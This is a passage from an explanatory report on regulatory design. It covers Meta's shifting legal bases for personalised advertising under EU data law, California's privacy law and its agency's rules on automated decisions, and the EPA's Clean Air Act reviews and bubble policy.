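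Meta said it would appeal. It also pointed out that the decision concerned only its legal basis and did not forbid personalised advertising, as the law firm Willkie (2023) reported. Meta was therefore free to look for another legal basis.

The dispute also tested the EDPB's authority over its members. The EDPB had told Ireland's regulator to open a new investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The regulator called this an overreach and went to court. The EU's General Court, which hears such challenges first, ruled for the EDPB in January 2025.

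### Legitimate interest, April to November 2023

In April 2023 Meta switched to legitimate interest as its legal basis for personalised advertising, which let it continue without asking for consent and left users to object afterwards. The switch had some support in the GDPR, under whose preamble direct marketing may be a legitimate interest.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled within three months, in a case from Germany. The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Facebook in 2019 to stop combining people's data from different sources without their consent, and a German court had asked the EU's judges to interpret the GDPR. On 4 July 2023, the Court held that a company can rely on a contract to justify using personal data only if the data is "objectively indispensable" to the service. It is not enough for the data to be useful or mentioned in the contract.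 Personalised content did not appear to pass this test, because Meta could offer the network without it.

On legitimate interest, the Court accepted that advertising was a lawful purpose but found that users' rights outweighed it. It reasoned that people cannot reasonably expect a social network, even a free one, to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. The Court also stressed the scale of the tracking, which covered much of what users did on other websites.

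On 14 July, before Ireland had acted on the judgment, Norway's authority temporarily banned the practice in Norway, and in August it began to fine Meta a million kroner a day. Meta tried to stop the ban in an Oslo court and lost, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. Norway then asked the EDPB to act for the whole European Economic Area. On 27 October the EDPB ordered a permanent ban on behavioural advertising based on contract or legitimate interest, and Ireland imposed it on 10 November (EDPB, 2023).

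Meta challenged that decision, and the General Court dismissed its case on 9 December 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), explains that the EDPB could order a final ban across the whole area even though only Norway had asked for help. The judges agreed that the matter was urgent, because Meta's conduct had affected millions of people and continued for months after its deadline. Meta can still appeal on points of law. It had already been unable to rely on either ground for three years by then, so the ruling matters mostly for the EDPB's power to act quickly again.

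### Paying to refuse

Meta announced its third approach before the EDPB published the urgent decision, as the National Law Review's *Irish DPA to Ban Meta from Processing Personal Data for Behavioral Advertising* (2023) noted. From November 2023, European users could consent to personalised advertising and use Facebook and Instagram free, or subscribe and see no advertisements. Anyone who refused both had to stop using the services. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone.

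Meta based its legal argument on the July judgment against it. The Court had said that people must be able to refuse unnecessary uses of their data without giving up the service. Companies should therefore offer them, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without those uses. The Court had also held that users can validly consent even when a company dominates its market, although dominance makes it harder to show that they consented freely. Because Meta offered an alternative for a fee, it could argue with some justification that it was complying with the judgment.

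Meta could also point out that newspaper publishers in several European countries charge readers who refuse tracking, and that the Austrian, French and Hamburg authorities had published criteria under which such offers might be lawful. A free service has to be funded somehow, and a rule that companies must serve people who neither pay nor accept profitable advertising would in effect set the price at zero.

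Critics answer that the judges' mention of a fee was only a passing remark, because the Court's formal ruling, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), does not include it. This reply is weak, because EU judges read a ruling together with its reasoning. A stronger reply is that the remark allows a fee only if it is "necessary" and "appropriate". A fee may not be necessary if a company can fund its service with advertisements matched to the page a person is viewing, which require no profile. The Court did not explain what makes a fee appropriate. Facebook earned about $19 per European user in the third quarter of 2023, while a web subscriber would have paid about €30 over three months. But that subscription also covered Instagram, and the people willing to pay are probably worth more to advertisers than the average user.

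The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities asked the EDPB for its view in January 2024, and it answered in three months. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) concluded that large platforms will in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between tracking and paying. The board urged them to consider also offering a free version with advertising that uses little or no personal data.

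The EDPB treated Meta differently from a newspaper because a reader can switch to another paper, while someone who leaves a large social network loses contact with the people on it. The platform therefore has more power over its users, and losing access does them more harm. The EDPB also held that a company may not treat data protection as an extra that people have to buy.

The opinion was less decisive than its conclusion suggests. Because it said "in most cases", Meta could argue that it was an exception, and the EDPB did not say what price would be too high. The opinion was also non-binding, as the law firm Hunton noted, so Meta did not have to follow it. Meta still asked the General Court to annul it, but in April 2025 the judges left the opinion in place, declining to hear the challenge because the opinion had no legal effect that they could annul.

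### How the design of a choice changes the answer

Experiments support the EDPB's doubts about whether a click shows what people want. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues varied the consent notice on a German website and observed more than 80,000 visitors. More people accepted tracking when the notice offered a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to approve each category or company. Highlighting the "accept" button also had a large effect. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively allow third-party tracking if websites asked about each purpose separately and left every box unticked.

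Midas Nouwens and colleagues reported in 2020, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Only 40 people took part, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their direction matches that of the larger German study. The researchers also examined 680 popular websites in the United Kingdom and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they drew from European law.

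Many people ignore a notice or click whatever removes it fastest, so these results do not give a true rate of consent. Indifference partly explains both a rate near zero with unticked boxes and a high rate with a bright button.

In *Paying for Privacy* (2024), Timo Müller-Tribbensee, Klaus Miller and Bernd Skiera studied European publishers that make readers either pay or accept tracking. Few readers paid, most consented, and the publishers' traffic did not fall. The researchers estimated that a publisher could earn 16.4% more this way than with an ordinary consent banner, because it could track more people. They also found that publishers charged more for avoiding tracking than they earned in advertising from a reader who accepted it. noyb, which campaigns against these offers, cites figures suggesting that 3% to 10% of people want personalised advertising, while more than 99% agree to it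 when refusal costs money.

The GDPR requires a company to prove that its users consented freely, which is difficult if almost no one pays the fee instead of consenting. The fee might still be fair, since people often choose the free version of things.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's first binding decision against the pay-or-consent offer came under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA imposes specific duties on "gatekeepers", a handful of very large technology companies designated by the European Commission, which enforces the law directly. Under Article 5(2), which has applied to Meta since March 2024, a gatekeeper may not combine a person's data from different services unless that person has been offered a specific choice and has given consent as the GDPR defines it. According to the preamble, people who refuse should get a less personalised but equivalent version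 of the service.

In July 2024 the Commission said in a preliminary view that Meta's offer broke the rule because it had no such version. Meta replied that its subscription followed the direction of the EU's highest court, as Fortune (2024) reported. On 23 April 2025 the Commission confirmed the breach and fined Meta €200 million. The finding covered only March to November 2024 because Meta then changed its offer, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025).

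The new version, from November 2024, cut the subscription to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 on a phone, and added a free option with advertisements that were less personalised, some of which people could not skip. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) objected that Meta showed this option later than the others and described it in unclear and non-neutral language. Those features changed people's choices in the experiments. Under threat of regular penalty payments, Meta then made further changes, which BEUC considered minor.

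In December 2025 Meta agreed to let users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less data for advertising with more limited personalisation. The European Commission (2025) called it the first such choice on Meta's networks.

Article 13 of the DMA is an anti-avoidance clause written for disputes like this one. It forbids gatekeepers to undermine their duties by any contractual, commercial or technical means, including interface design. They may not degrade the service for people who use their rights, make those rights unduly difficult to use, or present choices in a non-neutral way. A separate paragraph bars companies from splitting up services to stay below the thresholds for designation. If a gatekeeper circumvents its duties, the Commission can open proceedings and specify what the company must do.

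Unlike the British tax rule, Article 13 depends mainly on the effect of the company's conduct, so the Commission can object to a confusing screen without proving that the confusion was intended. Because nearly every screen steers people a little, a company that tries to comply in good faith can't be sure which designs are allowed. The April 2025 decision concerned the duty in Article 5(2) itself, so it gives little guidance on what Article 13 prohibits.

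Meta's defenders think the Commission has gone too far. The legal scholar Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, notes that the Commission considered a continuing breach possible even after Meta added the free option. He also criticises its stated willingness to ignore the economic harm that enforcement does to gatekeepers. The disagreement is about the legal standard. If a fee may be "appropriate" because a company needs to replace lost income, the authority has to consider that income, but if the law simply gives people a right to an equivalent service, the company has to bear the cost.

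### How long the replies took

| Meta's approach | Began | Binding reply across the area | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | May 2018 | Irish decisions, 31 December 2022 | 55 |
| Legitimate interest | April 2023 | Irish ban, 10 November 2023 | 7 |
| Pay or consent | November 2023 | DMA decision, 23 April 2025 | 17 |
| Free option with less personalised advertisements | November 2024 | No decision before Meta agreed to change it, 8 December 2025 | 13 |

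The last row gives the number of months until Meta's undertaking. The DMA's duties began to apply only in March 2024, and the Commission ruled on pay or consent 13 months later.

The difference between the first two rows suggests that standards are not inherently slow to apply. Authorities applied the same article of the same law to the same advertisements, but took an eighth as long the second time. In the first case, the lead authority sided with Meta and took until October 2021 to send its draft on Facebook to the other authorities. By the second, the EDPB had rejected a similar claim, the Court of Justice had ruled on the point, and Norway was willing to use the urgent procedure. Once authorities have settled what a standard requires, their interpretation also applies to other companies, which is harder to achieve by changing a number in a rule.

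Delay may still have been profitable for Meta. The €390 million in fines equals about €85 million for each year that it relied on contract. Its European revenue averaged roughly $20 billion a year over that period, so if avoiding consent raised revenue by 1%, Meta gained about twice as much as it was fined. The actual gain is unknown, and Meta also risked a much larger fine. But a company that can present a new argument each time it loses an old one has little reason to comply quickly unless the authority recovers the profits made in the meantime.

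A regulation the EU adopted in 2025, which applies from April 2027, is meant to shorten cross-border cases. It gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Under that limit, Ireland would have had to send its draft on Facebook to the other authorities by August 2020, at least 14 months earlier than it did.

### Proposed changes to data law

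In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision of EU data law as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text before any of it takes effect.

The draft would deal with some of the design tricks. Websites that want to store or read tracking information on a person's device would have to let that person refuse with a single click, and could not ask again for six months. Browsers could later send people's choices automatically, although news publishers would not have to obey those signals. These provisions would replace part of the standard with a rule and could reduce the data Meta receives from other websites. But the draft keeps the requirement that consent be freely given and sets no test for an appropriate fee, so it would not settle whether a platform may charge people who click "reject".

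Another change would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. Meta would gain little from this for its own users, who log in under their names. Advertising firms that track people by code numbers could gain more by arguing that the GDPR does not apply to them. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the new definition.

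The draft would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI systems, subject to a balancing test and a right to object. Meta has relied on legitimate interest to train AI on European adults' public posts since May 2025. The Court of Justice rejected that basis for advertising partly because users could not reasonably expect their data to be used that way. The draft would make the same objection harder to raise against AI training.

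## California's privacy law and its dedicated agency

Under the GDPR, Meta needed people's consent before it could use their data for personalised advertising. In California, a company may pass people's data on until they tell it to stop, and they can stop only the transfers that the law counts as a "sale". Advertising companies argued that their transfers were not sales. In 2020, the California law's first year in force, voters approved a measure that widened the definition, strengthened a clause against avoidance and created an agency to write and enforce the detailed rules.

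### The right to stop a "sale"

More than 629,000 Californians signed petitions in 2018 to put a privacy law on the ballot. Within days, the state legislature passed its own version, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), so that the sponsors would withdraw theirs. The act took effect on 1 January 2020 and lets residents tell a business not to sell their personal information. A business that sells personal information must disclose this and post a link marked "Do Not Sell My Personal Information".

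The act's definition of a sale covers renting data, disclosing it or simply making it available, but only in exchange for "monetary or other valuable consideration", meaning something of value. Sending data to a "service provider" is not a sale if a contract limits the provider to working for the business that supplied the data. For example, a shop can give customers' addresses to a delivery company under such a contract without the transfer counting as a sale.

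Online advertising is harder to classify. A shoe shop, for example, adds to its website a pixel, a small piece of code from an advertising company. The company learns which visitors looked at which shoes. It can recognise the same people on other websites, show them the shop's advertisements there and add the information to its profiles of them. The shop pays for the advertisements, but neither side puts a price on the data.

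### Why advertising companies said there was no sale

In *Ready for California's New Privacy Law* (2019), Facebook assured the public that it did not sell people's data and told businesses that many common data transfers were not sales. It had already told major advertisers in private calls that its web tracking needed no changes, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Fox Rothschild's *If ain't a sale don't fix it?* (2019). Some of its competitors introduced tools to stop collecting data about people who opted out.

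According to the Georgetown Law Technology Review, Facebook argued that no sale took place because it supplied its pixel for free, and that it received the data as a service provider.

The first argument depends on the website getting nothing in return for the data. Hahn and Ficarrotta (2022), lawyers at the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, called this the "third box" theory because it treated the transfer as neither a sale nor a transfer to a service provider. Under the theory, people could not opt out, and the recipient could use the data as it liked. In *It's time to end magical thinking about sales under CCPA*, they asked why a business would give away valuable data if it gained nothing. Their view carries some weight because they represented the industry that stood to benefit from the theory.

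A more careful version of the argument, described by the law firm Rutan, was that the act required a payment made specifically in exchange for the data. The shoe shop buys advertisements, and better targeting is part of what it pays for. Lawmakers could have covered every disclosure, but they included a condition about payment. Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces First CCPA Settlement* notes that the state's attorney general, who first wrote the act's regulations, had declined to settle whether advertising practices counted as sales. Still, 72% of respondents to an IAB survey of the industry believed that a publisher sold data when it put an advertising company's pixel on its site.

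The service-provider argument was sound when an advertising company only counted how many people saw one client's advertisement. It was weak for targeted advertising, which depends on combining data from many clients. The attorney general warned that a service provider that made one client's data available to others would be making a sale. NAI's *Considerations for Digital Media Publishers and Advertisers Seeking to Engage Ad-tech Companies* (2020), guidance from a trade body for advertising technology companies, warned publishers and advertisers that service-provider contracts could prevent ad-tech companies from offering them targeted advertising and related services.

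Google and Facebook therefore offered restricted modes. In its restricted mode, Google would not use the data to build profiles for personalised advertisements. The IAB (2019) wrote a standard agreement under which advertising companies became service providers once a person opted out. These arrangements used the exemption as lawmakers expected. A company that signed the same contract but kept combining data would have been breaking the law, though neither the visitor nor the shop could easily have found out.

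### The Sephora settlement

The attorney general tested the narrow reading in a case against Sephora, a cosmetics retailer. Trackers on Sephora's website let other companies learn what computer a visitor used, which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins she put in her basket, and her precise location. According to the attorney general, Sephora did not tell customers that it was selling their data, and it ignored the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends a "do not sell" signal to every site a person visits.

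In his complaint, the attorney general alleged that Sephora had given companies access to the data "in exchange for free or discounted analytics and advertising benefits". He counted both the analytics and the option to target advertisements as consideration. He also alleged that Sephora had no valid service-provider contracts with those companies.

Sephora settled in August 2022 for $1.2 million, nearly 32 months after the act took effect. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022) covers sales of data in return for analytics or for services that were free or discounted. For every company that received the data, Sephora had to offer an opt-out, sign a valid service-provider contract or stop the transfer. If a recipient offered a restricted mode, Sephora had to switch it on for all consumers.

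The settlement showed other companies what the attorney general would pursue, but it did not resolve the meaning of "sale". Sephora admitted no liability, and the judge approved the terms without a trial. The company told Courthouse News that the act used the word "sale" for the common practice of using cookies, and that its practices already complied.

Companies had risked little by trying the narrow reading, because the attorney general had to give a business 30 days to correct a violation before penalising it. A company could wait for a letter and then change its website. Sephora paid because it did not make the corrections in time. The right to a warning ended on 1 January 2023.

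### What the 2020 ballot measure changed

By then, voters had already responded by approving Proposition 24 in November 2020. Its main changes took effect at the start of 2023. The measure, officially titled *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020*, opens with findings that describe the 2018 right as covering advertisements that follow people from one website to another. Its sponsors wrote that description after the 2018 law passed, so it is only partial evidence of what legislators had intended.

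The measure created a second category, "sharing", which means passing on personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising", or advertising based on what a person does on other companies' sites and services. Sharing is covered whether or not anyone pays, so the regulator no longer has to prove what the shoe shop received for its data. People can opt out of sharing as they can of sales, and the required link now reads "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information".

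The measure also tightened the rules for contracts. Any company that receives data from a business must agree to use it only for specified purposes, protect it as the act requires, and tell the business if it can no longer do so. The contract must let the business check how the data is used and stop misuse. Service providers may not use the data for cross-context advertising, even if their contracts allow it.

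| Argument | Under the 2018 act | Since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The website receives nothing for the data | Disputed | The transfer is still "sharing" if it is for cross-context advertising |
| The advertising company is a service provider | Possible if it works only for that client | Not available for cross-context advertising |
| The company "shares" data but does not "sell" it | Did not arise | People can opt out of both in the same way |

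Some advertisers still argued for a "fourth box", in which a website neither sold nor shared data if it let another company collect the data, got no analytics in return and did not allow the collection for cross-context advertising. Hahn and Ficarrotta rejected this too, although on the wording alone it is the industry's strongest argument. The argument applies to little of the market, because advertising companies mostly want the data for advertising.

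A larger gap concerns companies that do not need to pass data on. A platform that shows advertisements based on what people do within its own services neither sells nor shares their data. The NAI warned in 2020 that strict limits on transfers would push advertising money towards such "walled gardens".

### The anti-avoidance clause

The 2018 act already had an anti-avoidance clause, which Justia's *Section 1798.190* (2020) reproduces. It required courts to disregard intermediate steps that were parts of a single transaction intended from the beginning to avoid the law, including its definition of "sell".

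The 2020 measure extended this duty to the new agency and to the definition of "share". Justia's *1798.190. Anti-Avoidance* (2023) shows that it also added a second ground, for steps taken "to purposely avoid" either definition by removing the payment. A publisher might give an advertising company data under a contract with no price, then receive free analytics under another contract a month later. If the publisher arranged this to escape the definition, the agency must treat the two contracts as one exchange.

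Both grounds depend on intention. The UK's tax authority can apply its general anti-avoidance rule without proving the taxpayer's intention, but California's agency would need evidence of it, such as emails or legal advice. A publisher that had always given data away, or had a plausible commercial reason for separate contracts, would be hard to catch.

### A new agency and a limit on amendments

Proposition 24 transferred the power to write regulations from the attorney general to a new California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which now calls itself CalPrivacy. The attorney general can still bring cases in court. A five-member board runs the agency. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the governor, the attorney general and other state officials appoint members with expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights. Voters told the agency to write rules on particular subjects, including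 people's rights over automated decisions, and to update some of the act's categories as technology changes.

The sponsors also wanted to protect the law from the legislature, which in 2019 had considered bills that the sponsors thought would weaken it. Under California's constitution, legislators cannot change a law that voters passed unless the measure itself allows it. Micheli (2020), in *How Can Prop. 24 Be Amended?*, explains that Proposition 24 allows amendments passed by a simple majority and signed by the governor, provided they are consistent with the measure's purposes and further them. Those purposes include strengthening privacy while "giving attention to the impact on business and innovation".

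This makes the law easier to tighten than to loosen. To relax a provision that turned out to be needlessly expensive, legislators would have to show a court that the change still furthered privacy, or go back to the voters. The law also became stricter when exemptions expired. The act had largely exempted data about employees and business contacts, but Proposition 24 extended those exemptions only until January 2023, and the legislature did not renew them.

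Under the limit, the agency can still choose a narrower rule when the act leaves it to define a term. Businesses could therefore focus on the agency's drafts, as they did with those on automated decisions.

### Automated decisions and the human reviewer

The agency began work in early 2023 on rules for "automated decisionmaking technology". It formally proposed them in November 2024, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The rules require businesses to notify people before using such technology for important decisions about them, such as whether to offer a job, a loan or housing. People can also ask how the technology works and opt out, although a business can often offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out.

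The early drafts covered technology that made a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it. A score could count if a manager used it as a primary factor in a decision. The CPPA excluded everyday tools such as calculators and spreadsheets but banned businesses from using them to get around the rules, giving the example of an employer that used spreadsheet formulas to choose which workers to dismiss.

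The final definition covers only technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it. The second phrase means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As Faegre Drinker sets out, human involvement requires a reviewer who:

- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
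- has the authority to make or change the decision.

For an employer that uses software to score job applicants, the change has the following effects.

| What happens to the score | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects everyone below a cut-off | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter approves the software's list without reading the applications | Covered | Covered |
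| A recruiter reads the applications but relies mainly on the score | Covered | Not covered |

A nominal reviewer, like the recruiter in the second row, does not exempt the employer from the rules. But the employer is the first to judge whether its review is good enough, and the agency sees the process only if it investigates. The second and third rows may look identical from outside, since a qualified person signs every decision in both. People also tend to defer to a computer's recommendation, especially when they are short of time.

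The rules set no minimum time for a review. At $40 an hour, a recruiter who spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 applicants costs about $330 for eight hours' work, while one who spends ten minutes on each costs about $6,700 for 167 hours. An employer that wants to avoid the rules cheaply will be tempted by the 30-second review, and the agency would have to show from records or interviews that the recruiter analysed nothing.

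The EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view of a similar loophole. The GDPR restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and in December 2023 the court held that a credit agency's score could itself be such a decision if a lender relied on it heavily. In California, the score could fall outside the rules if the lender's human reviewer analysed it properly.

### Why the definition narrowed

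Businesses had sound reasons for wanting a narrower text. A rule on tools that help people decide could cover much ordinary office software. The agency estimated that the whole package, which also covers security audits and risk assessments, would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in its first year. They also had a legal argument, since voters had asked for rules on automated decisions, and a decision that a manager makes with the help of a score is arguably not automated. Alastair Mactaggart, the main backer of both privacy laws, sat on the agency's board and voted against advancing the November 2024 draft.

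Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the state's AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. He appoints two of the board's five members, including the chair. The agency simplified the definition in May 2025. The final rules also dropped duties that businesses would have had merely for profiling people for behavioural advertising. This helped platforms that advertise within their own services, a practice the definitions of "sale" and "sharing" do not cover. The board approved the final version unanimously on 24 July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025).

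One member of the public objected that the agency had opened a loophole by deleting its references to artificial intelligence, because companies could claim their systems were AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA replied that the definition covers any technology that uses computation to replace human decisions. That reply is convincing, since deleting an example does not narrow a general definition. The change from "facilitate" to "replace" matters much more.

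Supporters of the narrower definition can argue that it gives employers a reason to put a competent person in charge of each decision, which may help applicants more than a notice would. Any benefit depends on how closely the agency examines the reviews. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the National Law Review, so there is no enforcement record yet.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

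In March 2025, more than four years after the vote that created it, the agency issued its first fine under the privacy act against a company that was not a data broker. Honda paid $632,500. By 17 November 2026 the agency had brought at least nine cases under the act, with fines totalling less than $9 million. In May 2026 it also joined the attorney general and district attorneys in a $12.75 million settlement with General Motors over data from connected cars. Separately, it has taken 17 actions against data brokers, companies that trade in information about people they have no direct dealings with, mostly for failing to register under another state law.

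The old argument about sales still comes up. In November 2026, Federal Express agreed to pay $2.975 million over the agency's allegation that it had falsely said it did not sell or share personal information while taking part in cross-context advertising (CalPrivacy, *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*, 2026). The agency also applied the act to the company's dealings with other businesses, which the expired exemption had largely protected.

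Most cases concern companies whose opt-outs did not work or were hard to use. Federal Express's web form did not affect its online trackers, and its cookie controls malfunctioned. LocateSmarter, a data broker, made people supply part of their Social Security number to opt out (CalPrivacy, 2026). PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets to school games, sent people to opt-out tools run by advertising trade groups. The agency did not accept this as a substitute for the company's own method, according to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations*.

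These are breaches of the law or careless compliance with it, not uses of a loophole. Once the definition covered nearly all advertising transfers, companies gained less from arguing about it but still lost money whenever someone opted out. A confusing form could reduce that loss, much as the design of Meta's consent screens did in Europe.

The fines are small for large companies. The act originally allowed $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional, so ignoring 1,000 opt-out requests could cost at least $2.5 million if each one counts separately. By comparison, Federal Express takes in more than $2.975 million every hour.

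Orders to change conduct may matter more than fines. Hertz, which paid $1.55 million, must test its opt-out methods every quarter and review each new tracker before using it. According to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), the clothing retailer Filson had 30 days to stop all device-based sales and sharing with advertising companies, and cannot resume until it can certify that it complies. Filson was fined only $217,987 because it showed that it could not pay millions, but losing targeted advertising could cost it more.

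From January 2027, another state law will require browsers to offer a simple setting that sends the opt-out signal automatically. People who switch it on will not have to find each company's opt-out form, though websites will still have to obey the signal.

No court or agency decision appears to have applied the anti-avoidance clause. The agency's announcements describe direct breaches of the opt-out and notice rules, which are easier to prove than a plan to avoid the law. The wider definition also removed much of the need for the clause, since a company cannot avoid the definition of "sharing" by giving data away. The clause may still have discouraged some schemes. Hahn and Ficarrotta cited it to advertisers as a reason to abandon the third box, and a company's lawyers can do the same without a precedent. Because the agency's cases have mostly ended in settlements, judges have had little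 chance to decide how much evidence of intent the clause requires.

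## American clean-air law and the limits courts put on delegation

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to re-examine its main air-pollution limits every five years with the help of outside scientists. The Act also gave rise to the best-known American case on whether an agency or the courts decide what an unclear law means.

### The five-year review

The Act's national limits cover six common pollutants: carbon monoxide, lead, nitrogen dioxide, ozone, sulphur dioxide and particulate matter, which includes soot and other fine dust. The EPA sets a limit for each one in outdoor air, and states must cut emissions wherever the air exceeds it. The main limits must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the EPA may not consider the cost of tightening them (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *National Ambient Air Quality Standards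 (NAAQS) Review*, 2025).

Congress added the five-year review in 1977. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, describe it as a last-minute detail in a compromise between the House and the Senate. A review has four main steps:

1. EPA scientists summarise the research on the pollutant's effects.
2. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, examines the summary and recommends keeping or changing the limit.
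3. The Administrator, who heads the EPA, publishes a proposal and invites public comments.
4. The Administrator makes the final decision and must explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

This is adaptive regulation in Schrepel's sense, with a compulsory review date, a duty to consult outsiders and a way to change the standard without going back to Congress. If the EPA misses the date, anyone can ask a court to enforce it.

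Reviews of the particulate matter standard changed which particles the EPA measured as well as how much it allowed. The first limit, set in 1971, applied to the combined weight of particles of almost every size. A plant could therefore help its area comply by catching coarse dust, which weighs the most, while still releasing the fine particles that reach deep into the lungs. As evidence grew that smaller particles did more harm, the EPA switched to measuring particles under 10 micrometres in 1987 and added a limit for those under 2.5 micrometres in 1997. It has since lowered the annual fine-particle limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 and then 9.

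Other limits have changed less evenly. The EPA cut the lead limit by 90% in 2008. It lowered the ozone limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion in 2015 (McCarthy and Lattanzio, 2016, *Ozone Air Quality Standards*). The carbon monoxide limit dates from 1971.

### Late reviews and hurried ones

The EPA has seldom met the five-year deadline for reviewing its air-quality standards. According to McCray and colleagues, it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. Its 2013 revision of the soot standard was partly a response to a court order (Esworthy 2015, *Air Quality*). When the EPA completed an ozone review in December 2020, it announced that this was only the second review it had ever finished on time.

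The delays extend beyond these reviews. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, a report by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, checked more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines and found that the agency had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute is a free-market think tank that wants to limit the EPA's discretion, but environmental groups have made the same complaint in court for decades.

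The EPA finished its 2020 reviews of the ozone and particulate matter limits on time, but with less expert advice. In 2018 it had announced a faster procedure and disbanded a specialist panel that advised on particular pollutants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). The advisory committee then objected that the draft ozone assessment did not provide "a comprehensive, systematic assessment of the available science". The Administrator replied by citing the need for timely reviews, according to comments from NACAA (2020), an association of state and local air agencies. Both reviews left the limits unchanged. McCray and his co-authors think a longer review cycle might be adequate, given the pace of science.

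The table uses dates from Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's survey of the six standards, and adds five years to the date of the last full review.

| Pollutant | Main limit last changed | Last full review | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 | 2016 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | 2021 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 2010 | 2018 | 2023 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 | 2024 |
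| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Fine particles | 2024 | 2020 | 2025 |

In April 2026 nobody was suing to force the EPA to complete any of its overdue reviews. Jenner & Block says this is because environmental groups, the usual plaintiffs, expect the current EPA to reach conclusions they would dislike. The deadline therefore works mainly when someone who can afford to sue expects to like the result.

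### How rarely agencies plan to adapt

McCray and his co-authors studied how often American regulators commit in advance to updating a rule. They collected 32 reported initiatives, mostly in environment, health and safety. To qualify as "planned adaptation", an initiative needed a prior commitment to re-examine a policy and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review.

Only five initiatives qualified: the air-quality reviews, aviation safety, the monitoring of approved medicines, and two programmes that update nutrition standards, one for people and one for animals. Over half of the initiatives failed an earlier test, because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they made no substantive change to a rule. Other programmes changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence without changing any rules. The highway safety agency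 published a series of studies of its own rules, but its staff knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result.

The search was informal and relied on suggestions from lawyers and officials, so five out of 32 is not a reliable rate. But it probably overstates how common the practice is, since people were more likely to suggest programmes with some reputation for reviewing their rules.

In the main cases, the pressure to adapt came from outside the agency. Agency staff told the researchers that their budgets barely covered new rules. Officials also worry that people will not take a rule seriously if it may soon change, or that changing it will look like giving in to pressure. Even interest groups that lost the original argument seldom push for regular reviews. The researchers guess that firms value stability more than a better rule, and that public-interest groups fear they would lose again.

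Planned reviews also encourage research, since few funders will pay for studies of a question the regulator has closed. Congress gave the EPA extra money for a ten-year programme on particles because the results would inform reviews already scheduled.

### The bubble

The 1977 amendments also required a company to get a permit before building or modifying a "major stationary source" of pollution in an area that exceeded a national limit. The permit required very strict emission controls. The Act described a stationary source as "any building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits pollution, a phrase that could mean a single boiler or an entire refinery.

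In 1981 the EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source of pollution, as if a bubble enclosed it. A company could then add a new polluting boiler without the permit that the Clean Air Act required for major new or modified sources, as long as it cut emissions elsewhere on the site enough to keep the total from rising significantly.

A hypothetical plant emits 1,000 tons a year, 200 of them from an old boiler. A new boiler would emit 120 tons with ordinary controls or 20 with the strictest ones.

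| What the company does | Total emissions |
|---|---|
| Replaces the boiler under the bubble | 920 tons |
| Replaces it and installs the strictest controls | 820 tons |
| Keeps the old boiler because the strict controls cost too much | 1,000 tons |

The strict reading gives cleaner air if the company replaces the old boiler anyway, but the bubble is better if the cost makes the company keep it. With these figures, the strict reading cuts emissions more on average only if the chance that the company replaces the boiler is above 44%.

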